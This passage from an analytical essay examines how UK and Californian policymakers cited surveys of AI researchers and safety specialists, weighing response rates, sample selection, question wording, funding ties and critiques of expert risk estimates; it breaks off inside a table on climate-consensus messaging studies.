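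*Frontier AI* cites the 2022 AI Impacts survey for its dates but leaves out researchers' answers about the chance of extremely bad outcomes, which were the basis of the claim that Mitchell criticised. The omission was defensible, since the survey had a response rate of 17% and a critique was already in circulation. But it meant that the government used the survey, its better evidence, only for the dates, and relied on an article, two famous people and an open letter for the more contentious question of extremely bad outcomes.

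The two passages also present the views in a different order. In Annex A, GO-Science first says that nobody can rule out an existential threat, then that many experts find it highly unlikely. *Frontier AI* starts with the doubters and ends with the worried experts. Quoting only the second half could make the UK government sound relaxed in the first case and frightened in the second.

The government concludes from this evidence only that the risks need further research, however likely they are. Both camps could accept that, so officials did not have to decide which was larger or which was right. A law requiring a licence to train a large model would be much harder to defend on the same evidence.

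Boswell distinguishes between using experts to lend authority to a policy and using them to make an organisation look fit to be in charge. The summit papers seem closer to the second use. They argue for hardly any particular policy but display their experts prominently; one lists 50 names and another puts a review panel at the top. The government was about to host other countries, so showing that it had listened to all sides was valuable in itself. The consulted experts also affected the scenarios in Annex A, so the listening wasn't just for show.

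### A list of practices without a survey

A specialist survey would have been most relevant to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, because both are about what AI companies should do. The government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and it meant this document to help readers judge them. The document describes nine processes. Many leading companies had already made commitments on six of them in July 2023, including red teaming, security and identifying AI-generated content. The other three are preventing misuse, controlling training data, and "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and what it will do when a model reaches that level.

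The government says the document "consolidates leading thinking in AI safety" from research institutes, universities, companies and civil society. Neither the text nor its seven footnotes name a survey of specialists or researchers, but much of the content matches the 2023 specialist survey.

| Practice in the 2023 survey | Support (agreement rate, or average from −2 to 2) | Counterpart in *Emerging processes* |
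|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 98% | Assessments before development and before deployment |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 98% | Tests before, during and after training, and after deployment |
| Third-party audits | 98% | Outside evaluators test models, especially before deployment |
| Safety restrictions on use | 98% | Content filters, limits on suspicious users, identity checks |
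| Reporting accidents and near misses | 1.7 | Reports of both to government |
| Registering large training runs | 1.1 | Details of the model and planned computing power go to government before training |
| Notifying government before deployment | 0.9 | Notice when a model reaches a risk threshold, and again before deployment |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 0.4 | General lessons and some incident details shared, but no notice of each release |

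The top of the table is consistent with officials having worked from either the survey or the companies' own promises. The practices with below-average scores are more informative about whether officials used the survey. The government included early notice of training runs and releases although specialists were lukewarm about both, and it had an obvious reason of its own to include them, since it would receive the notice.

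The government stopped short of the one practice that had failed to win a majority in the survey. The document gives other reasons for limiting what companies tell each other: details of particular models may be commercially sensitive, and some firms could gain an unfair advantage. The overlap with the survey therefore does not show that officials had read the results.

The UK government describes outside testing in far more detail than a survey could have supplied. It suggests that evaluators should have enough time, be able to fine-tune the model, and have access to versions without safety measures, so that they can judge what would happen if someone removed those measures. It also wants evaluators to be free to discuss their results, within limits. Officials could have learned from the 2023 survey that specialists liked the idea of outside testing, but they must have learned from other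 sources how to carry it out.

The UK proposals on company governance match the survey findings less closely than the EU's Code of Practice does. The government proposes that boards approve a company's scaling policy, that named individuals be accountable for key decisions, and that companies separate roles within risk management. It does not mention the chief risk officers, board risk committees or internal audit teams that later appeared in the Code.

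The government thanks the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey, in a list of ten entries that also includes the Alignment Research Center, RAND and the Future of Life Institute. Contributors commented on drafts, discussed research questions or suggested practices, but the document does not record who suggested what. A footnote on how training data can make a model more dangerous cites a paper on frontier AI regulation led by Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the survey. The officials therefore knew some of his work and had contact with his organisation, so it would be a little surprising if nobody had mentioned the survey to them.

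The survey and the paper share a contributor as well as similar content, which is a stronger link than similar content alone but is not evidence that the survey influenced the paper. Staff at the Centre for the Governance of AI could have recommended outside testing even if they had never run a survey about it. Nine other contributors could also have recommended it, and the companies had already promised it.

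The government also had little reason to cite a survey, even if its officials had read one. It presents the nine processes as a "potential menu", not as requirements, and says their order does not reflect their importance, so it does not need to show that experts support each one. A survey becomes useful later, when a government has to choose a few of the practices to make compulsory.

### Later UK papers

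The summit papers show how officials handled expert opinion in one month of 2023, and the UK may not have kept to that standard afterwards. It is unclear whether later documents cite specialist or researcher surveys. The main ones to check are the government's February 2024 response on AI regulation, the House of Lords inquiry into large language models, parliamentary briefings, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' September 2026 report, by which time all four of the main specialist surveys were available to cite.

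Readers checking survey citations in UK policy papers should look at the qualifications as well as the numbers. *Frontier AI* gives the response rates in a note, and Annex A warns about selection bias in the body of the paper but not in the summary. An official who reused a sentence from either, much as California's Assembly staff reused the Senate's material on expert concern, could easily omit the caveats. In parliamentary inquiries, readers should also distinguish the figures in campaign groups' written evidence from those that a committee repeats in its own report.

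## Whether the results support the claims made from them

Suppose a legislator reads that 98% of respondents to the 2023 specialist survey thought AI companies should commission third-party audits, and then tells a committee that experts agree the law should require them. For that to follow from the survey, four things have to be true:

- The invitees who did not answer mostly agree with those who did.
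- The invitees as a group think roughly what the rest of the field thinks.
- Someone who accepts a one-sentence statement about audits would also accept a worked-out version, with its costs and deadlines.
- Someone who thinks companies should commission audits also wants the law to make them do it.

Arithmetic can put limits on the effect of non-response. The rest takes judgement, and there the legislator's claim is much weaker.

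### The people who did not answer

Of the 92 people invited, 51 answered, and 50 of those agreed with the statement about audits. Agreement among all the invitees could be anywhere from 54% (50 of 92), if none of the 41 who didn't answer would have agreed, to 99% (91 of 92), if all of them would have. This range holds whatever reasons people had for not answering.

The range covers every possible case, including very unlikely ones, whereas a margin of error describes only the chance variation in a random sample. Agreement among the invitees would fall below 75% only if at least 23 of the 41 who did not respond withheld their agreement, as only one of the 51 respondents did. That could happen if people ignored the survey because they disliked its premise. Someone who thinks AGI is mostly hype might well delete an email about what "AGI labs" should do. But even if none of the 41 agreed, 50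 of the 92 invitees, a majority, supported audits.

At least 47 people agreed with 16 of the 50 statements, which is a majority of everyone invited, whatever the nonrespondents think. A majority is not certain for the two statements about telling a government in advance. In the response counts that Schuett and colleagues published, 37 people agreed that labs should notify a state body before deploying a powerful model, so agreement among the invitees could be from 40% to 85%. For registering large training runs, the range is 43% to 88%.

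The range of possible agreement is even wider for the optional statements, which many respondents skipped. Only 37 people rated the statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing one, and 21 of them agreed. This counts as majority support in the paper, but agreement among all 92 invitees could be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

For a survey with a low response rate, the worst case tells a reader almost nothing. AI Impacts heard from 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023. If its 70% figure on safety research held for all its respondents, the share among everyone contacted could be anything from 11% to 95%. The organisers therefore need other evidence that the people who answered were not unusual. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who has led every round, offers several pieces:

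- The vague invitation gave most people no hint that the survey would ask about extinction.
- About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the later ones.
- Respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment as everyone else, 5%.

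The last of these is the most convincing. If people with almost no interest in the subject give the same answer, committed campaigners can hardly be responsible for the 5% median. Grace concedes that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, and that women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate. But her defence is mainly about the extinction answers. It is less reassuring about the 70% and 73% figures that Senator Wiener's office used, since people with ordinary views on extinction can still have unusual views on research priorities.

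Schuett and colleagues sent extra reminders in the last three days of their survey to make the sample more representative. They acknowledge that the people who answered may still differ from those who did not.

### The people nobody invited

The range from 54% to 99% applies only to the 92 invitees. If 300 people in the world are qualified to judge how AI companies should manage risk, then 208 of them never received the questionnaire, and agreement among all 300 could be as low as 17%. If 1,000 people are qualified, it could be as low as 5%.

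The organisers picked the 92 invitees by hand, so how closely the invitees resemble the wider group of experts depends on how well the organisers chose. If the organisers had drawn the names at random from a complete list of those experts, a statistician could have calculated how close the resemblance was likely to be.

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, published two anonymous evaluations of *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* in May 2025. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both evaluators rated the paper highly and found it valuable for policy and for discussions of AI safety. It also discloses a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) calls the paper insightful and policy-relevant, but warns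 that safety-minded people may be over-represented among the respondents.

Schuett and colleagues conceded much of this in 2023, writing that their list leaned strongly towards people with a track record in AGI safety and governance. They suggested that future surveys include junior and less well-known people, safety engineers, scholars who study technology and society, and specialists from aviation and nuclear power. The aviation and nuclear specialists would be especially useful on audits, because career reactor inspectors know how inspections fail and few AI researchers have had occasion to learn this.

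The researchers see the sample's lean towards AGI safety as partly a strength, and for some purposes it is. People who have thought about dangerous capability tests for years will give better answers about them than people new to the subject. But most people who build a career on AGI safety already think the danger is serious. A computer scientist who finds the worry exaggerated may understand the technology just as well, but would have no track record in the field and probably would not have been invited.

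### Who wrote the list of practices

The second evaluator was more concerned about how the statements were chosen. Some came from the AI companies' own practices and plans, and company staff agreed with the list more than anyone else did. The evaluator therefore suspected selection bias and recommended an explicit rule for which statements to include. This possible bias weakens the argument that AI companies would not mind a law based on the survey, since their staff may have been endorsing what their employers already did or planned to do.

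The scores only partly support this suspicion. Tests for dangerous capabilities, which the leading companies were already working on, averaged 1.9 on the scale from −2 to 2. Board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams, which the companies did not appear to have, averaged 1.3 or 1.4. But emergency response plans averaged 1.6, even though Schuett and colleagues could find no public information about whether any company had one. Respondents may have rated familiar practices higher, but they also supported practices that companies had not publicly promised.

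At the end of the questionnaire, respondents could also suggest practices the researchers had missed. They suggested 50, including whistleblower protection, caps on model size and public predictions of how often harmful incidents would occur, but only two came from more than one person. The suggestions were bound to vary somewhat, because respondents had just rated the obvious ideas. Still, the consensus is about a list the researchers wrote, and specialists who had to draw up their own lists might have shown much less agreement.

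In a heading, The Unjournal asks whether consensus was overstated, but the example beneath it concerns a different claim, that the findings suggest AI companies need to improve their risk management. The second evaluator thought this might well be true but could not see how it followed from the results. The criticism is fair. Respondents rated what companies should do, not what they were doing, so the claim depends on the researchers' own search of public information.

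The stronger criticism is about emphasis. The second evaluator pointed out that agreement with a practice could mean many different things, and wanted the paper's stated results to reflect this more. The paper includes caveats, but mostly in a section near the end, while the blog post by Schuett and colleagues has "Broad Expert Consensus" in its title. "Consensus" reasonably describes what 51 people thought about audits, but readers will take "expert" to mean experts in general. A press officer in a hurry is also more likely to copy a title than a limitations section.

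### What the statements left out

One statement reads, "AGI labs should establish appropriate safety restrictions for powerful models after deployment", followed by examples. Few people would probably oppose restrictions described as "appropriate". Other statements call for "adequate" measures against espionage and for a pause in development when a company detects "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Such words let each respondent set the standard. Someone who would pause only for a model that could design a pandemic and someone who would pause at the first sign of deception can both choose "strongly agree", even though they would disagree about what a law should require.

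The statement about audits does not specify who pays, how long an audit takes or what happens if the model fails. The first evaluator observed that the statements mostly captured agreement in principle, and asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or audits if these significantly delayed product releases. The statements also did not specify a date, and Schuett and colleagues note that some respondents may have been thinking of what companies should do now, and others of what they should do as AGI approaches.

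The researchers suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, and they call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". They argue that once people know which practices have broad support, others can work out the details. This is a good defence of the survey as a guide to further research, but it doesn't help a legislator much, because a bill consists largely of the details. The survey didn't address the questions about audits that came up over SB 1047, such as who would conduct them and when they would become compulsory.

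Respondents could also agree with all 50 statements without giving anything up. A legislature has limited time and political support, so it needs to know which measures specialists would choose first. The top-ten lists from the 2024 survey come closer to showing this, and almost two-thirds of respondents put third-party audits on theirs. That share is lower than 98%, but it is better evidence for a legislator who has room for only a few duties.

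In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues also presented an argument by Stuart Russell about the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its makers really want. More than half of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But when asked to compare it with other problems in AI, respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable. Politicians could therefore use the same survey to argue for or against more funding, depending on which result they quoted.

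### From "should" to "must"

Agreement with even a detailed statement about what companies should do would not show support for making it law. A legal duty adds a regulator, penalties and a text that is hard to change. A specialist could believe that every company should test its models for dangerous capabilities and still oppose making it compulsory, because current tests are crude and a statute might keep them in use for years. Another might doubt that the regulator could hire anyone able to judge the results.

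On the other hand, respondents may have been keener on legislation than their answers show. At the workshop held alongside the 2023 survey, participants discussed why good practices might not spread, mentioning the incentive to race and the possibility that companies would give up profit for safety only if their competitors did the same. Anyone who finds this persuasive has a reason to want a law, since voluntary promises would fail when they became expensive. According to Schuett and colleagues, participants also named binding regulation as one way to put pressure on companies. The questionnaire had no questions about legislation or about respondents' reasons for agreeing.

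Among the statements that mention governments, support was 73% for notifying a state body before deployment and 78% for registering large training runs. Support for reporting accidents and near misses was 96%, but that statement combined reports to governments with reports to other companies, and gave an incident database as its example. Some respondents may have supported the database without feeling strongly about reporting to governments. Companies can also notify governments voluntarily, so respondents who agreed that they should did not necessarily agree that the law should require it.

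The later surveys come closer to asking whether a legislature should pass a law, but they don't quite ask it. Respondents in 2024 judged how well legal duties would work, and those in 2025 agreed that governments should be able to enforce thresholds. The 2025 result supports legal force more directly than anything in the 2023 survey, so an advocate of regulation would do better to quote it than the 98%. But it is about thresholds, so it doesn't show support for a law on audits.

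### How far wording moves an answer

AI Impacts has tested its wording properly, by giving different versions of some questions to randomly chosen groups of respondents. Because the groups were random, a large difference between their answers must come from the questions and not from the people.

| What differed between versions | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Form of the question about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance within 17 years when respondents named a year for a given probability; within 34 years when they gave a probability for a given year |
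| "Every task" or "all occupations" | 50% chance by 2047 for tasks; by 2116 for occupations |
| Chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5% from AI advances in general; 10% from people's inability to control AI; 5% from AI advances within 100 years |
| Examples of "AI safety research", with or without work on bias | No significant difference; 70% overall wanted it to have higher priority |

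The two forms of the date question should lead to the same answer, because they ask for different points on the same curve. A person who thinks the chance reaches 50% in 2045 can say so in either form. The organisers' 2016 survey had the same problem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that framing affected all the prediction questions and that earlier research gives no clear guidance on which form is more accurate. Grace and colleagues give the two forms equal weight. This is sensible, but it means the headline date of 2047 depends partly on how the researchers chose to average the answers.

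The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is even larger, at almost seventy years, but it is harder to interpret. Respondents who got the question about occupations considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs before answering it, and only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The researchers do not know which difference mattered. A legislator could use this survey to say either "AI researchers expect machines to outperform us by 2047" or "AI researchers expect our jobs to be safe until the next century", and the date in each claim would come from the survey's results.

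The extinction answers differed little by comparison, but the difference was illogical. Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while the group asked about AI in general gave 5%. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps mentioning a specific danger made extinction easier to imagine.

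The 70% figure held up when one more example was added to the question's long definition of safety research, but this was a mild test. Both versions of the question defined safety research broadly, even including policy research on maximising the public benefits of AI, and neither mentioned what society would have to give up. The result therefore does not show what the figure would be if the question mentioned a trade-off.

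AI Impacts defends its method partly by saying that it looks for these effects and reports them. The organisers also tested the questions by having people think aloud as they answered. Grace argues that the forecasts disprove the common assertion that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. She also argues that policymakers have to act on guesses about the future in any case, so they should hear from well-informed people. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and it hardly matters to her arguments whether the median is 5% or 10%.

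Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The low estimates came from people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed this effect only once, and that AI researchers who have thought more about the subject give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other AI researchers. This makes it less likely that her respondents' estimates would fall as sharply if they were asked the same way, but only a direct test could rule it out.

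The researchers published only one wording of each statement in the survey that produced the 98% figure, so nobody can tell how much the answers depended on the wording. They could have shown half of the respondents a version that added "even if this delays release by three months", but with about 25 people in each half, they could have detected only a large effect. Wording is hard to test this way in a survey of a small field, which is a good reason to treat the survey's percentages as less exact than they look.

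### When researchers name their own worries

A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named existential risk. The article's subtitle is "Our survey suggests not".

The most common topics among the 3,718 answers that the team analysed were:

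- malicious use: 10.6%
- misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use: 9.9%
- misinformation: 8.8%
- impact on jobs: 7.1%
- public misunderstanding of AI: 5.4%

This and the AI Impacts result, in which the median researcher gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance, can both be true. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, but all worry more about unemployment because they consider it nearly certain. Their median estimate for extinction would be 5%, yet none of them would name it as their biggest worry.

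The two kinds of question also produce different errors. A direct question raises a topic and requires an answer, so some respondents give a number for something they had never considered. An open question collects whatever comes to mind first, which may depend on recent news, and misses any concern that ranks second. The 3% is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers are concerned about extinction, and Karanam's subtitle claims more than the result supports. The result does show that few researchers regard extinction as their main worry, which readers of the AI Impacts headlines might not have guessed.

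The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the coding by hand, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4%). Combining all four would probably overstate concern about existential risk, since a person can worry about control without expecting a catastrophe, but it could raise the figure to as much as 10.4%, about the same as for malicious use.

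For legislation, the top category, malicious use, may matter more than the dispute over extinction. It covers deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public, so it would include an attack with an engineered virus, one of the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address, as well as fraud with cheap software that no frontier AI law covers. Karanam notes that respondents often did not specify which kind of misuse they meant, so supporters and opponents of a frontier AI law could both cite these answers in their favor. The category for regulation (4.0%) is even less useful to either side, because it combines people who fear too little regulation with people who fear too much.

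AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey's methods. It puts the survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey. It also says that the UCL team did not make clear how it chose the survey population and apparently excluded about 20% of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is defending a rival survey, but a 4% response rate is a serious weakness regardless. A vague invitation also matters less when the question is open, so the lack of a direct prompt about extinction does not remove the risk that unusual people answered.

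### What a legislator could safely say

A safe sentence about a survey identifies the respondents and stays close to the question they answered. The right-hand column below gives shorter versions that go beyond the results.

| Survey | Safe to say | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | "Of 51 AI safety and governance specialists who answered a survey, 50 said leading AI companies should commission outside audits before releasing powerful models." | "98% of experts want the law to require audits." |
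| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | "In a survey answered by 76 specialists, almost two-thirds put third-party audits among the ten measures they thought would work best together." | "Experts have shown that audits prevent harm." |
| Survey on thresholds, 2025 | "Specialists who took part agreed that governments should be able to enforce safety thresholds, but were divided over using training compute to gauge risk." | "Experts support the AI Act's compute threshold." |
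| MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026 | "A panel of 272 specialists put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 AI risks, if companies and governments carry on as usual." | "Experts see a 10% chance that AI will kill millions by 2030." |
| Grace and colleagues, answers from 2023 | "In a survey that 15% of the AI researchers contacted answered, 70% of respondents to one question wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority." | "70% of AI researchers want AI regulated." |
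| UCL survey, as reported by Karanam | "When asked what worried them most about AI, about 3% of the researchers who answered named existential risk and about 11% named malicious use." | "97% of AI researchers are not worried about extinction." |

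## The objection that the surveys create a false appearance of consensus

A legislator could quote every survey accurately and still mislead colleagues if a small group of like-minded organisations had produced all of them. Critics of AI safety advocacy have made roughly this complaint since 2023. Put together from scattered versions, the argument runs:

1. Organisations that want particular policies run the surveys.
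2. They mostly question people from their own network.
3. They, or the people who quote them, present the answers as the opinion of experts in general.
4. Lawmakers and the public give weight to what experts think.
5. The surveys therefore make experts look more united than they are.

Most of the critics were writing about AI Impacts' surveys of machine learning researchers or about open letters. Some of their points also apply to specialist surveys, and the point about networks fits those surveys better than it fits its original target.

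### Who runs and pays for the surveys

Much of the suspicion concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will benefit people most and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. In the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns, blames "Effective Altruism organizations" for both AI Impacts' 2022 survey and its misrepresentation in the media. Another Techdirt article, *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, reports that more than 90% of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement on extinction risk, came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker in the same movement.

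Opponents of SB 1047 used the point against the bill. In August 2024, Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* claimed that "one-sided narratives" from the Center had swayed lawmakers while mainstream experts were busy with their own work. Some supporters of regulation make a similar complaint. AlgorithmWatch, whose *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) calls for urgent governance of today's models, objects that effective altruism and longtermism, a related school of thought about the far future, receive "outsized resources".

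In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a piece of reporting from Washington, an AI and biosecurity researcher says sheer repetition pushes lawmakers to focus on existential risk. The researcher spoke anonymously for fear of losing funding. One anonymous source can't establish how far this influence reaches, but the researcher's fear is modest evidence that a few funders matter a great deal in this field.

The first premise fits some of the surveys better than others. The funding link is documented for AI Impacts. The 2023 specialist survey names no funder, but its organisers said they hoped to inform legislation, and half the team behind the 2024 survey worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI policy. The premise fits the 2025 survey on thresholds less well because the OECD, an intergovernmental body, helped to run it.

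Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to the respondents, to get more of them to answer. She argues that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to thank the donor.

This is a good answer to the charge that researchers bend their results to please funders. It doesn't answer the subtler worry that funders who fear human extinction choose to support researchers who already want to ask about it. That choice would affect which surveys exist even if no researcher tried to please a funder. A funder worried mainly about discrimination might have paid for an equally good survey that produced quite different headlines.

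An organiser's motive is a good reason to check a survey, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong. People rarely run surveys on AI policy unless they have an interest in it. Medicine has the same problem with companies that test their own drugs, and deals with it partly by having them register a study's design in advance. Schuett and colleagues did this in 2023. They also put their questionnaire, analysis plan, code and data online, and reported where they had departed from the plan. They withheld demographic details and written answers to protect respondents' identities. That was reasonable, but a critic would need something like those details to work out how many respondents shared an employer or a funder with the organisers.

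### Whose opinion gets counted

AI Impacts invites every author it can reach who has published at any of six large AI venues, so the second premise is mostly false for its surveys. Critics instead object to its choice of venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, points out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list leaves out the main AI ethics conferences. She ignored her own invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do more work, and she suspects that surveys like this attract junior people who get less email.

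Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

AI Impacts accepts that some people refuse for such reasons. A very small informal poll suggested that they might make up about 10% of non-respondents. Grace also notes that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. Her survey is therefore less narrowly focused than Dietterich suggests, but Mitchell's objection still holds. Someone who studies how AI harms people now is an expert on AI risk in the ordinary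 sense, but AI Impacts would contact them only if they had published at one of its six venues.

A deeper selection effect lies in who becomes an AI researcher, and changing the mailing list would not remove it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan, a reviewer of the UK's *Frontier AI* paper, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that people often enter the field because they believe AI can change the world. Someone who believes this, they add, can rationally expect the change to be terrible. They describe the smaller AI safety community as insular and think a high estimate of doom has become a way to show commitment within it. They conclude that policymakers owe that community's views on AI safety no special deference.

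That conclusion is directly relevant to the specialist surveys, whose organisers chose respondents partly for their record in AI safety. The 33 people who agreed to be named in 2023 include three who worked for or advised Open Philanthropy and one from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey. They also include people who are clearly not campaigners against extinction, such as Noah Feldman of Harvard and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto. Another 18 respondents were not named, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sample belonged to one network.

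Specialists are still the right people to ask about specialist practices, as structural engineers are about inspecting bridges. But people become structural engineers whether or not they think bridges are about to fall down. If people enter AI safety largely because they already fear disaster, their agreement that companies should take precautions is less informative than the engineers' agreement would be. Their preferences among precautions are still informative, because someone who fears disaster has good reason to care whether an audit would work.

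The lab staff agreed most with practices that their own employers would have to pay for, which weakens the objection that respondents came from a single network. A campaign that surveyed only its allies might not have included Google DeepMind. But the organisers invited the lab staff for their knowledge of safety and governance, so they may have expressed the views of a company's safety team rather than those of the executives who set its budget.

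### From respondents to "experts"

The blog post by Schuett and colleagues has a sweeping title, but its first sentence gives the number of respondents and their sectors. It also reports that only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement.

The qualifications tend to disappear when other people, academics as well as press officers, summarise the results. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) states that "AI experts express broad support" for regulation and safety measures. One of the studies it cites for this compared experts with US voters, and appears to be *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). The 2024 study emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences, offered each $50 for ten minutes' work, and got 120 participants, or 1.5%. A reader of the later paper would have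 to follow the reference and open the supplementary materials to learn this.

Weiss-Blatt found a similar leap behind the slogan, which Melanie Mitchell had criticised, that about half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction. Of the 738 respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey, only 149 answered one version of the extinction question and 162 answered another. Only 81 people put the chance at 10% or more.

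Weiss-Blatt is right about the slogan but wrong to suggest that most respondents skipped the question, because AI Impacts showed each version only to a random group. The 81 are exactly half of the 162 who answered the second version, and the result from a random 162 of the 738 respondents would normally be within about seven percentage points of the result for all 738. Generalizing from the 738 respondents to all AI researchers is the weak step, because more than four-fifths of those invited did not reply.

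Citations of open letters can hide the signatories' different reasons for signing. According to *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, many signatories of the pause letter did not believe that AI threatened human existence and signed to draw attention to other risks. A survey with a question about each concern can distinguish these people from those who feared extinction, which a count of signatures cannot do.

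The organisers published both the split over training compute and the finding that most AI researchers think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones. They would probably have left these results out if they had wanted to exaggerate agreement.

### Whether expert guesses deserve weight

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more radical complaint, which would apply even if every expert had answered. They think nobody knows how to estimate the chance of extinction from AI, so adding up experts' guesses produces a number with no more authority than the guesses had. They call simply surveying researchers and presenting the totals "misinformative".

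They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a number. An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but there is no record of civilisations that built superhuman AI. An astronomer can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid by combining physics with counts of small impacts, but AI has no comparable theory. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which deserves trust only if the forecaster has a good track record.

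Narayanan and Kapoor argue that for very rare events a track record can't show which forecasters are accurate. They imagine two forecasters who both always know the true probability. The first reports it, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. The second forecaster's score is barely worse, because few events are that rare and the penalty for each is very small. They calculate that reliably showing the first forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring method and around a trillion with another.

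A community could overestimate catastrophes for decades without any sign of it in its scores. A 2022 tournament paid forecasters to spend months trying to persuade each other about existential risks, but few changed their minds. At the end, a quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the specialist forecasters put it near zero.

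Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that putting probabilities on rare or unique events is useful, including for policy. She argues that others can check numerical forecasts, at least on questions about AI progress whose answers will become known, and that policymakers can use them alongside scenarios. The podcast Doom Debates more harshly accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability is a degree of belief. This criticism misses much of their point, because they largely accept that people can have such degrees of belief and ask why a government should restrict anyone's freedom based on them.

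A commenter on the essay made a better objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restricting AI development is unnecessary or that it would probably increase the risk, yet they assert both. Part of their answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restrictions. This is a respectable political principle, but the statistics don't support it over the view that the burden belongs on the companies building the technology.

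*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes a middle position. It accepts that experts' judgement may be the best evidence available but recommends asking them for things other than probabilities.

Most questions in the 2023 specialist survey were about what companies should do, such as whether they should commission audits. These are not forecasting questions, and the lack of past extinctions does not make them harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible, and incident reporting could easily be one. Their essay is a strong objection to using a 5% extinction estimate to justify a law, and some of the same criticism applies to the MIT panel's estimates for 2030. But the essay does little to weaken the 98% agreement in the 2023 survey. Its criticism applies partly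 to the 2024 effectiveness ratings, because respondents were judging how well measures would prevent harms that have mostly not happened yet.

### What people do when told that experts agree

The fourth premise is psychological, and researchers have tested it many times, mainly with climate change. In a typical experiment, they tell some people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, tell a control group something unrelated, and then compare the two groups' answers.

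Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, ran one of the best-known versions with 1,104 Americans. Participants estimated the share of scientists who agree, saw the message as plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor, and then estimated the share again. The researchers proposed that perceived agreement is a gateway to support for action. In their model, people first correct their idea of what scientists think, which slightly changes their own beliefs and how much they worry, and these changes slightly raise their support for action.

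Nine years later, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, including van der Linden, repeated the basic test with 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). In both studies, the message has less effect on outcomes that are less directly related to what it says.

| Outcome | US study, 2015: change from before to after, on a 100-point scale | 27-country study, 2024: difference from the control group, in standard deviations |
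|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 12.7 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 3.9 | 0.06 |
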